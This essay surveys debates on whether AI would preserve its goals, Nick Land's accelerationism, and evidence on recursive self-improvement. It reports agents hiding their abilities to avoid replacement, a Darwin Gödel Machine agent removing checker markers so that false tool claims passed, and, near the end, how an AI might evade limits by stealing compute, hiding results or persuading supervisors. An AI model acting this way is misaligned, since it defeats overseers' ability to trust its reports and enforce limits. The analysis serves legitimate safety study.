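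A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, answering that the failure comes later, when she no longer has the goal. The critic responded that not taking a necessary step is irrational, no matter when the failure occurs.

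The critic is right about any agent that judges the future by its present goals. Suppose a paperclip AI can make ten paperclips today in either of two ways, but the second will also make it want cakes instead from tomorrow. If it would otherwise make ten more paperclips tomorrow, the first option is worth 20 paperclips and the second 10, so it keeps its goal. An agent that considered only today would be indifferent between them. An agent that judged each day by the goal it had on that day might prefer to acquire a very easy goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reports a bias towards keeping present desires, which gives the critic some support.

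In the online discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually useful. But he says the argument shows only that giving one up is not irrational, and doesn't predict what any agent will do. It therefore leaves open whether real AI systems will care about their future goals. Many current agents get their goals from a prompt. An agent asked to speed up a piece of code will probably test the new version for errors without considering whether the code will help train a rival. Such an agent might help build a successor because that was its task, without the fear that Salib describes.

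Even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument affects only part of Salib's, because it applies only when an agent changes itself and its old goal disappears. If the agent builds a separate successor and keeps running, it still has its old goal, and a successor that doesn't share that goal may prevent the agent from achieving it.

### Why an intelligence maximiser might go ahead

An intelligence maximiser would have less reason than most agents to decline to improve itself, because a smarter successor with other goals might still serve its goal. Suppose it wants to maximise the total intelligence in the world, which is 10 units if it doesn't improve itself. A successor that kept this goal would raise the total to 100, while one that wanted paperclips might raise it only to 60 before switching to making them. Improving itself would then be worth at least 60, compared with 10 for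 declining, however unlikely the successor was to keep the goal.

This depends on how the engineers defined the goal. If only the machine's own ability counts, and an unfaithful successor is not the same machine, the successor may be worth nothing and the 10% threshold applies again. The successor might later reduce total intelligence by destroying other intelligent systems, or by cutting back its own mind once its factories ran well. If the goal counts intelligence over the whole future, those losses could outweigh the early gain. If they don't, an intelligence maximiser would be a poor partner in any agreement to hold back from self-improvement, because it has much less to lose from a successor that escapes its control.

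### The predicted plateau

Salib's argument leads him to predict that progress will plateau for a time once AIs reach roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He counts an AI as human-level if it can do any cognitive task about as well as an average person. Such an AI should be able to see the risk of building a successor, but would find alignment about as hard as people do. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

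No plateau had appeared by late 2026. The loss figures Cotra and Denain analysed had been falling faster since early that year. Current models are also hard to place on Salib's scale, because they can produce groundbreaking mathematics and still do badly at some ordinary work. Salib's reasoning assumes abilities generally rise together, though he admits this could be wrong.

Events so far don't refute Salib's prediction, because people still decide whether to train the next model. AI does a growing share of the research, but it does so because developers assign the work. Salib warned that people could waste the opportunity by pushing AI past human level themselves, and he noted in the interview that leading laboratories were deliberately building systems to help improve AI. His argument therefore offers little reassurance while developers remain eager to keep improving AI.

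Experiments offer only indirect evidence about what AIs would choose. The agents that hid their ability to avoid replacement in Zhang and colleagues' study fit Salib's view that existing systems have reason to resist better ones, but the Google DeepMind models that accepted shutdown to make way for a more capable system do not. Neither experiment let a model decide whether to build a successor or gave it reason to think the successor might have different goals.

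## Whether intelligence tends to become its own goal

If an AI declined to improve itself, as Salib expects, it would do so to protect the goals it already had. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks this caution fails in the long run. In his view, only agents that keep becoming more intelligent last, and they eventually want nothing else. If he is right, the difference between the pi machine and the intelligence maximiser is temporary, because pi machines will either turn into maximisers or lose to them.

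### Land's case against fixed goals

Land is the central figure in accelerationism. According to Williams's *Escape Velocities* (2013), Benjamin Noys coined the word for French thinkers of the 1970s who wanted to break through capitalism's limits by turning it against itself. Land's version treats capitalism and artificial intelligence as much the same process, which he wants to speed up.

Land makes his main claim about goals in a blog post called *Against Orthogonality*, which Pollack quotes and disputes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land begins with the drives that Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. He claims that these drives, which most writers regard as means to other ends, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that every final goal in nature began as an instrumental one that grew out of proportion. Pollack finds this history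 plausible. If nature is all there is, people feel love and loyalty because those feelings helped their ancestors pass on their genes.

Evolutionary history is evidence against Land's conclusion as much as for it. Loyalty may have begun as a means, but people now value it for its own sake, and it isn't one of Omohundro's drives. If evolution can turn one useful habit into a final goal, it can do the same with many others.

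Land's other argument, which he calls the will-to-think, adapts a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he foresees the murders and opposes them. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land thinks Gandhi must either take the pill or trust something above intelligence as a guide to what is right, and that anyone who reasons their way to a refusal is relying on the intelligence they refuse to strengthen.

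But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or first work out which changes to his values he would welcome. Refusing the pill need not be self-undermining either, since people can use reason to conclude that an untested drug is not worth the risk. An AI deciding whether to build a successor faces a similar gamble, and in both cases the answer depends on the odds and the stakes.

Economics offers a better example of a means becoming an end. Vincent Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, argues that competition forces firms to put most of their profits into better means of production, so that improving those means becomes the purpose of the whole system. If two firms each earn 10% a year on their capital, and one reinvests all its profits while the other pays half to its owners, then after fifty years the first has grown about 117-fold and the second about 11-fold. Lê thinks that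 Bostrom and Omohundro saw how useful such means are but did not go on to treat them as the end. Land agrees with most of this. Still, the owners of the larger firm may want to spend their wealth on themselves as much as anyone, and have only delayed doing so.

### The argument from selection

An essay of 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, turns Land's view into an argument about which agents survive. It accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist somewhere among all possible minds. It denies that a system which reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay bound to a narrow goal left over from training. The argument has four premises:

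1. An agent's picture of the world changes as it learns, so an agent with a narrow goal must keep working out what the goal means in the new picture.
2. This work uses resources, and so does resisting changes that would make the agent's motives more adaptable.
3. In a competitive world, agents that bear such costs tend to lose to agents that don't.
4. Agents that directly value intelligence, open options and a better picture of the world avoid these costs.

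On this argument, competition favours agents that value intelligence for its own sake. For a machine that thinks in terms of fields and particles, "paperclip" is an awkward concept, much as "soul" was for Tegmark's AI. A machine rearranging a galaxy would have to decide exactly what counts as a paperclip, which a person ordering some does not. Even a small disadvantage could matter in a long enough contest. If the work of defining its goal left one of two otherwise equal agents 1% smaller each year than it would have been, its rival would be 2.7 times as large after a century and about 23,000 times as large after a thousand years.

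The essay also appeals to human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they ended up mapping the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A desire for status led to rockets, abstract mathematics and chess obsessions that ruined people's lives. The essay calls this weak evidence, which seems right, because human drives have widened in many directions as people learned more, including towards pursuits such as gambling that have little to do with becoming more intelligent.

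The argument is not meant to reassure anyone about safety, because the kind of superintelligence the essay predicts could be indifferent to whether people survive. According to the essay, most of the near-term danger comes from powerful but unreflective systems with access to money, automated laboratories and the means to attack computers. Such a system could do enormous damage long before competition affected its goals.

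Five findings would count against the view, according to the essay:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve the literal goals of their training, even when their picture of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that aim at intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
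- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, either in people or in AIs.
- A single dominant AI locks in a narrow goal before competition can act.

The last would still allow the theory to be right eventually, though according to the essay it would be much less comforting. The first requires goals to be preserved perfectly, which hardly anyone expects. Trained systems already fail to keep to their literal targets, as the CoinRun agent did. But that agent acquired another narrow goal and showed no sign of moving towards intelligence as a goal. To support Land, researchers would have to find that goals drift in that direction.

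### Wanting intelligence and using it

Selection acts on what agents do, and an agent that wants intelligence only as a means can pursue it just as hard as one that wants it for its own sake. When each month of improvement doubled its speed, the pi machine behaved exactly like an intelligence maximiser for eight months out of ten. During those months, a rival with intelligence as its final goal would have gained no advantage from that goal.

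*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a paperclip maximiser could do science and gather computing power "for now". But it argues that success in competition also depends on whether an agent's motives hold together when it reflects on itself, revises its picture of the world and meets things it never anticipated.

This answer assumes that the agent must define its goal continually, but the agent could postpone most of that work. While it has rivals, a paperclip maximiser needs to know only that more capability will mean more paperclips later. It can settle what counts as a paperclip after it has won. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who has written at length about Land, makes the related point that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser might agree on nearly everything for the first million years or so, because both would want to collect energy and build computers.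 They would disagree about what to do with the results. Competition therefore penalises an agent for devoting resources to its goal too early, not for having the goal.

An agent that values intelligence for its own sake still has to decide whether a larger total, a higher peak or a better score counts as more intelligence, and the answer may change as it learns. It may also put too much effort into improving itself. If survival depends on defending territory, an agent that keeps redesigning its mind when it should be building defences will lose to one that improves itself only as far as that helps it survive. Selection would then favour agents that treat intelligence as a means and judge its usefulness well.

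Taylor describes how a means could still take over. If one part of a mind scores possible futures by a simple, fixed rule while the other parts grow more intelligent, those other parts might develop their own aims and find ways to bypass the scoring part, much as people use contraceptives even though evolution selected their genes for reproduction. This could happen through faulty design, without any competition between agents. It is a good reason to doubt that a simple goal would keep control of the mind, but the new aims could be almost anything.

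### Simple copies and early winners

A commenter on the essay used ants, which have done very well with little intelligence, to argue that huge numbers of simple agents might beat a few clever ones if small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful tricks from one another. If a simple program doubled in number every day and a clever one every ten days, then after thirty days one simple program would have become more than a billion, and one clever program would have become eight. Even if each simple copy used only a thousandth as much computing power as a clever one, the simple copies would together use more than 100,000 times as much.

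The reply was that ants are not competing with people to control the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The essay itself describes intelligence as adaptation to adaptation, meaning that it helps an animal in every niche, while a claw helps in only one. How much this helps depends on how often conditions change. If a specialist gains 10 in familiar conditions and nothing in any others, and an intelligent agent gains 6 in all conditions after accounting for the demands of its larger brain, the specialist does better if conditions are familiar more than 60% of the time.

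Large brains have been rare for most of life's history. Land takes this as a sign that evolution could hardly ever keep a powerful mind enslaved to the purposes of its genes. A simpler explanation is that large brains use a lot of energy, and most animals wouldn't benefit enough from one to make up for it. The reply about ants is therefore convincing for a contest over the whole future, where foresight would matter a lot, but it gives little reason to expect intelligence to win every earlier contest.

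A more serious problem for the argument is that a system with a narrow goal might need to win only once, early on, if it could then disable every rival and keep things as they were. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the crux, and replies that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully foresee. Real neural networks are also messy and prone to drift. The essay argues that a system able to conquer everything would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training.

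But the winner could notice this and not care. Many parents know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they still love them. The need to stay alert also gives the winner a reason to keep its intelligence as a means, but doesn't make intelligence an end. Drift is the stronger part of the reply, since even a well-guarded goal might change over millions of years. With no rivals left, though, competition would not push that change towards intelligence.

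Land's own account of history supports the same conclusion. In his conversation with Lê, he says that capitalism first broke out in northern Italy because the city states there could not coordinate. If one city refused a new technique, its engineers could sell the technique to a neighbour. He thinks China was extremely good at preventing capitalism for a long time, and might contain it again if China ever dominated the world without competition. Lê is more confident that politics can alter only the speed of the process. Land sympathises, but doesn't think the outcome is safe from interference. If people could contain the process by removing competition, a single dominant AI presumably could too.

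### Goals that change with intelligence without becoming it

Taylor's position, the obliqueness thesis, lies between Bostrom's and Land's. Bostrom treats intelligence and goals as independent axes, while Land thinks agents move along a diagonal, towards valuing more intelligence. Taylor thinks intelligence pushes goals in some directions but leaves much about them undetermined.

One reason is that some goals require concepts. A rabbit has no preference about how the stars are arranged, and it would have to become able to think about stars to acquire one. Another reason is that agents with little intelligence often have inconsistent preferences, like Omohundro's traveller who drives in circles. Finding and removing such inconsistencies takes thought, so more intelligent agents should tend to have more consistent preferences. But two perfectly consistent agents can still want different things,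 such as digits of pi and artificial diamond. Taylor's view therefore explains why an agent's goals would change as it learned, but it doesn't imply that all agents would end up with the same goals. It is also harder to test than Land's, because it predicts that goals will change but not how much or in what direction.

Selection may produce many goals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that organisms never reduce their values to a single score. Evolution has given them layers of what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", internal checks that reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. A more advanced animal can also picture the pain of stepping into a thorn bush and walk around it. Each check is an imperfect stand-in for survival, so evolution has kept adding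 others to catch that check's mistakes. An agent that valued only intelligence would have no such protection if its one measure were faulty.

This is a good reply to Land because it relies on natural selection, the process he trusts most, which has produced animals that care about food, warmth, company and much else. He could answer that evolution is slow and that self-improving machines would go further in the same direction. But Heylighen explains this variety of goals by arguing that no single measure can cover everything that matters in a complicated world, and machines would face that problem too.

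Heylighen draws a more reassuring conclusion about current AI. He argues that developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, so the systems become eager to please and have no drive to survive or dominate. He also thinks that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that an intelligence without values could not tell which of countless possibilities deserve its attention. That may be true, but a system could have enough values to guide its attention and still have bad ones. Selection for usefulness also has not kept agents from seeking what would help them with a task, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. And if AI systems ever had to compete for their own computing power, they would face some of the pressures that Heylighen thinks they have escaped.

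### Whether a universe of growing intelligence would be good

Even if Land is right about where competition leads, the result could be terrible. Pollack objects that Land would accept a future of ever greater intelligence even if human beings and their concerns were left behind. Pollack sides with humans whether or not there is a purpose beyond nature. If there is one, he argues, Land can't know that people are unable to find it. If there isn't, people are free to choose their own purposes, and Pollack would choose the health and happiness of human societies.

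One can also value intelligence for its own sake. Taylor cares more about people than about other animals largely because people think better, and suggests that dogs as intelligent as people might deserve as much concern. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* reasonably adds that a universe in which humans are no longer central need not be empty, because other minds might produce understanding and beauty of their own.

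The examples, however, combine intelligence with other things that people value. A universe could be full of machines that solve ever harder problems, with nobody in it who feels anything. Anyone who thinks that universe is no better than a universe of rocks values intelligence for what usually comes with it. Someone who thinks it is better values intelligence in itself, but still might not want to give up every living person to get it.

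Effective accelerationism (e/acc) makes a broader case for growth. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", and a few others started this online movement in 2022. They urged people to follow the "will of the universe", by which they meant a tendency in physics towards larger and more intelligent civilisations that capture and use more energy. Land has influenced some of the same circles. According to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, the investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint" of his thinking. Elon Musk's hope of spreading intelligence through the universe sounds similar, but he wants humanity to remain part of it.

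The movement's physics starts from the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not decrease. It also draws on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside energy source may, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate more energy. Life could be one such arrangement, and a technological civilisation could be a more effective one.

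The argument is weakest in the step from there to intelligence. Heylighen notes that flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves by dissipating energy, without any intelligence. In full sun, a square metre of black rock absorbs close to 1,000 watts and gives it off again as heat. If a solar panel covered the rock, perhaps 200 of those watts could run a computer first, but they would become heat as well. A defender could rightly reply that only an intelligent species digs up uranium and releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ore for much longer. But the second law does not require that energy to be released by any particular time, and it permits a civilisation to grow, stay the same size or die out.

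Even a real tendency in nature would not show what people should want. Bacteria tend to evolve resistance to antibiotics, and doctors have good reason to fight it. If the universe were certain to fill with intelligence, nobody would need to help, and if the outcome depends on human choices, people need a reason to choose it. Williams similarly accuses Land of reducing questions about what is rational to questions about what exists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence, and treats Yudkowsky as the model deep atheist. Someone with that outlook could accept all of Land's predictions and conclude that people should try to prevent what he predicts.

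Accelerationists can answer that they value growth and intelligence regardless of what physics favours. This position is coherent, but they still have to defend it on its merits against other values, and the people whom the growth would displace can reasonably ask how they would benefit.

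## How these arguments bear on recursive self-improvement

An AI that wants more intelligence, whether as a final goal or as a means to other goals, may not be able to get much of it. The best-known argument that recursive self-improvement would succeed is still I. J. Good's from 1965.

### Good's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
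2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, but he also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes today's leading models fairly well.

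The third step assumes that an ultraintelligent machine would be better at design than the people who built it, so it should be able to improve on the best machine they could build, which is itself. But Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, and thousands of people, supported by a chip industry, would probably have built it. A machine that could outdo each of them separately might not match all of them together unless it could run as many copies.

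The fourth step has a larger gap. Good's four steps don't establish how large each improvement would be, although he called the explosion unquestionable. The gains could shrink until progress all but stopped, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time. Chalmers fills the gap with a premise he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

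### Motive, ability and returns

Recursive self-improvement therefore requires a motive to improve the system, the ability to do so, and enough improvement from each round to drive the next.

Instrumental convergence concerns only an AI's motive to improve itself. Even if every possible AI wanted to become more intelligent, that would not show that any of them could. Whether an AI can improve itself, and how much it gains by doing so, depends on how hard AI research is and what resources it needs. An AI's goals have little effect on either.

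The conditions don't all have to hold within a single machine. A company that wants a better model could tell its current model to work on one. The current model could then provide the ability without having the motive, and the returns could depend partly on how many chips a factory can deliver.

### How returns build up

Suppose the first round of improvement adds 1 unit of ability. If each gain is half the previous one, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If each gain is 1.5 times the previous one, the gains are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, and their total grows without limit.

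| Each gain as a multiple of the last | Total after ten rounds | Limit of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 1.5 | 113 | None |

Shrinking gains can still be harmful. In the second row, each gain is smaller than the last, yet the total approaches ten times the first gain. The table also doesn't show how long each round takes. A process whose gains grow by 50% each round would be easy to monitor if a round took five years, but very hard if it took a day.

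*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the same idea with a nuclear pile. When a uranium atom splits, it emits neutrons, which may split other atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

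Fermi could control the pile because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the slower decay of fragments of the split atoms. Without these late neutrons, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the level every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Yudkowsky uses the pile to describe three positions on how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He doesn't offer it as evidence about AI.

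In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more work for each step in performance, so the return grows only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 6.908, adding that gain to the original work raises the yield to only 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would together accomplish only slightly more than one.

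In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. No single AI contributes more than a tiny share of progress, so growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a possibility they called "foom". Gradual growth could still be startling, since Hanson predicted that an economy run by AI would take between a month and a year to double in size.

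Yudkowsky defends the third position, the "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1. Part of his evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in thinking did not require exponentially more selection. People have also never been able to use what they gained from agriculture or science to give themselves larger or faster brains, but an AI could do the equivalent.

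Yudkowsky admits that this version of the evolutionary argument is "incredibly oversimplified". How long evolution took is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for an engineer, and evolution selected for much besides intelligence. The argument from the contrast with human brains is stronger, because people can already copy and rewrite software in ways they can't copy or rewrite a brain. An AI therefore has ways to use its intelligence to improve itself that people lack, but the contrast doesn't show how much it would gain from them.

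His distinction between prompt and delayed effects also applies to self-improvement. An AI that finds a more efficient program can use it at once on the machines it has, but if it designs a better chip, it must wait for a factory to make it. An intelligence explosion fast enough to surprise people would therefore probably have to come from software.

### Estimates for a software explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens if AI takes over all AI research while the stock of computers stays fixed. It begins with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs, which write two papers a month. Each further doubling requires more papers, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

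| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both rows. In the fizzle, the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of AIs only doubles, so progress slows. In the explosion, the number of papers needed grows by half each time, and the growing workforce more than makes up for it. All the later doublings, however many there were, would happen within eight months of the start. Physical limits would end the process before then, but nobody knows how far above human ability those limits are.

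Forethought summarises the contest between harder problems and more researchers in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, this equals 1, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Starting from a first doubling of one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would still become 32 times as capable in about 300 days. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

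Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Most of the figures that Forethought collected come from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
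| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. The estimate for image recognition is more careful, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for either a fizzle or an explosion.

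Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for methods that improve a model after its main training. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more and more computers to work with. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 70% as long at the top. Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely" under these assumptions, but the range itself does not strongly favour either outcome.

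*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. One reader also proposed studying the tasks that AI would have to take over, including what prevents it from learning continually or from few examples. These studies would test AI's abilities as well as returns, and might reveal a missing skill that growth curves would not show.

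Progress could speed up at first even if self-improvement later fizzles out. The computing power that trained an advanced model could run millions of copies of it, which partly answers the worry that one machine could not match the thousands of people who built it. Forethought guesses that these copies could cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two. But early systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

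### Computing power and experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which need computers. Suppose researchers spend 50 days of a 100-day project thinking and writing code, and the other 50 waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking and coding instantly would finish in 50 days. An AI a thousand times more intelligent would also need 50 days unless it found a way to run fewer or faster experiments.

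This objection also affects the estimates of r. Suppose software doubled twice while research effort doubled once, which makes r equal to 2. If half of that progress happened only because researchers had more computers for experiments, effort alone produced one doubling, and r is 1. An explosion would then no longer follow from the same data.

Forethought answers that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If someone found a way to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could check each design for bugs before running it, or stop a run as soon as they had learned enough. They could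 also focus on the programs built around a model, which take little computing power to test.

These replies show that the number of useful experiments could still grow with a fixed stock of computers. But Forethought concedes that past data may overstate the progress possible on fixed hardware, because each new generation of hardware let researchers find methods that work only at that scale. The size of this effect is still unknown, and it could determine whether r is above or below 1.

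Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Forethought replies that efficiency gains can shorten it. A thirtyfold gain could let developers train a system with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time, reducing a two-month run to 20 days. If the first run took 60 days and each later run took two-thirds as long as the one before, even an endless series would finish within 180 days. But this requires another large efficiency gain before every run, so the reply depends on the high returns it is meant to defend.

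### Where the motive comes from now

People already want AI to improve AI. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, cites reporting on a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin called for the company to turn its models into "primary developers". He described the end goal as "AI takeoff, or AI that can improve itself". OpenAI and Anthropic also use their models in research on later ones.

Recursive self-improvement can start even if no AI has it as a goal, since a model can help build its successor just because it was assigned that task.

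Companies supply a motive for improving AI, which weakens the connection between instrumental convergence and an intelligence explosion. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence entirely could still expect an explosion, because the returns to self-improvement might be high, while someone who accepts it could expect none if they think the returns might be low. The evidence from current systems is mainly about whether AI can improve itself and how large the returns are.

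### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system began with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a short program that let it run commands and edit files. Each round had four steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
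2. The parent studied records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent wrote that feature into a copy of its own program.
4. The system tested the new agent on coding tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

The archive let the system return to agents that had first looked unpromising. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

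After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the system's first agent on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix faults in real Python software, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model in the same two agents | 19.0% | 59.5% |
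| Polyglot, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

A human programmer might make the same improvements. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of the whole file, to try a task several times, and to have a model choose the best attempt. The last two rows show that these changes were useful beyond the model and test used to develop them. Selection still seems to have inflated some scores. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, compared with 30.7% on the full set.

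The result most relevant to recursive self-improvement comes from a comparison run in which the original agent made every change. The agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents, so some of each gain helped produce later ones.

The experiment doesn't show that returns grow over many rounds. The language model stayed fixed throughout, so the agents could improve how they used it but could not make it more intelligent. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would keep producing gains. They also wrote the rules for choosing parents, and the agents could not edit those rules. People supplied the motive, so the agents never had to decide whether they wanted to improve.

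In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. A program checked for false claims by looking for special markers in the agents' records. One agent removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker then reported success, and the agent's score improved even though it had not solved the problem. A person reading the code could catch this, but the same trick would be much harder to find after many generations of changes, or in a system whose builders relied on the score alone.

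Later work extends the method. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to make changes, which brings them closer to full recursion. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. It would favour an agent that scores 45% but whose descendants average 60% over one that scores 50% but whose descendants average 48%. An agent's skill at its own work is therefore separate from its ability to produce better agents, and returns to self-improvement depend on that ability.

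### Evidence from AI companies

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. After Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the AI systems were helping researchers design models, generate training data and fix bugs, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

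The two accounts can both be true. Suppose developing a model takes 100 days, including 20 days of writing code, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The coding then takes 5 days and the whole project takes 85, so development speeds up by about 18%. An engineer would notice a dramatic change in daily work, even though it might barely show on a chart of overall progress. AI might also have become more useful between October and late November. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measure of how much AI contributed, so his remarks are weaker evidence for a speed-up than the report is against one.

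A wider study, of more than 700 software firms, found a similar gap. Coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software their companies shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. AI companies may be better than ordinary firms at removing these obstacles because they have more to gain.

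Google's finding does not quite rule out that AI contributed to the pace of progress. If new ideas were becoming harder to find, progress would have slowed without extra help, and AI could have kept it steady. The finding is evidence against an explosion already under way at Google. It is weaker evidence about how close one might be, because development could speed up sharply once AI takes over the last tasks people still do.

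Choosing experiments might be one of those tasks. If an AI chose them well enough to halve the computing power a laboratory needed to learn the same thing, the laboratory could run twice as many useful investigations on the same machines. That would partly answer the objection about bottlenecks. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of computing power, and deciding which problem is worth a year of work could be a different skill from choosing experiments.

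AI still falls short on some parts of research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could "not yet" automate that work. Even if a model selected excellent experiments, people might still have to frame the question and judge the results, and their working hours would then limit the pace of research.

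### When an AI's own motive would matter

An AI's own wish to improve would matter if people wanted to slow recursive self-improvement. Companies are already discussing limits on AI capability, and a limit works only if the systems doing the research respect it. Yudkowsky points out that when Fermi's team slowed the reaction in its nuclear pile by inserting a neutron-absorbing rod, the uranium bricks did not try to push the rod out. An AI that wanted to keep improving might look for a way around a limit. It could steal computing power, hide experimental results, or persuade its supervisors that another round of improvement was safe.

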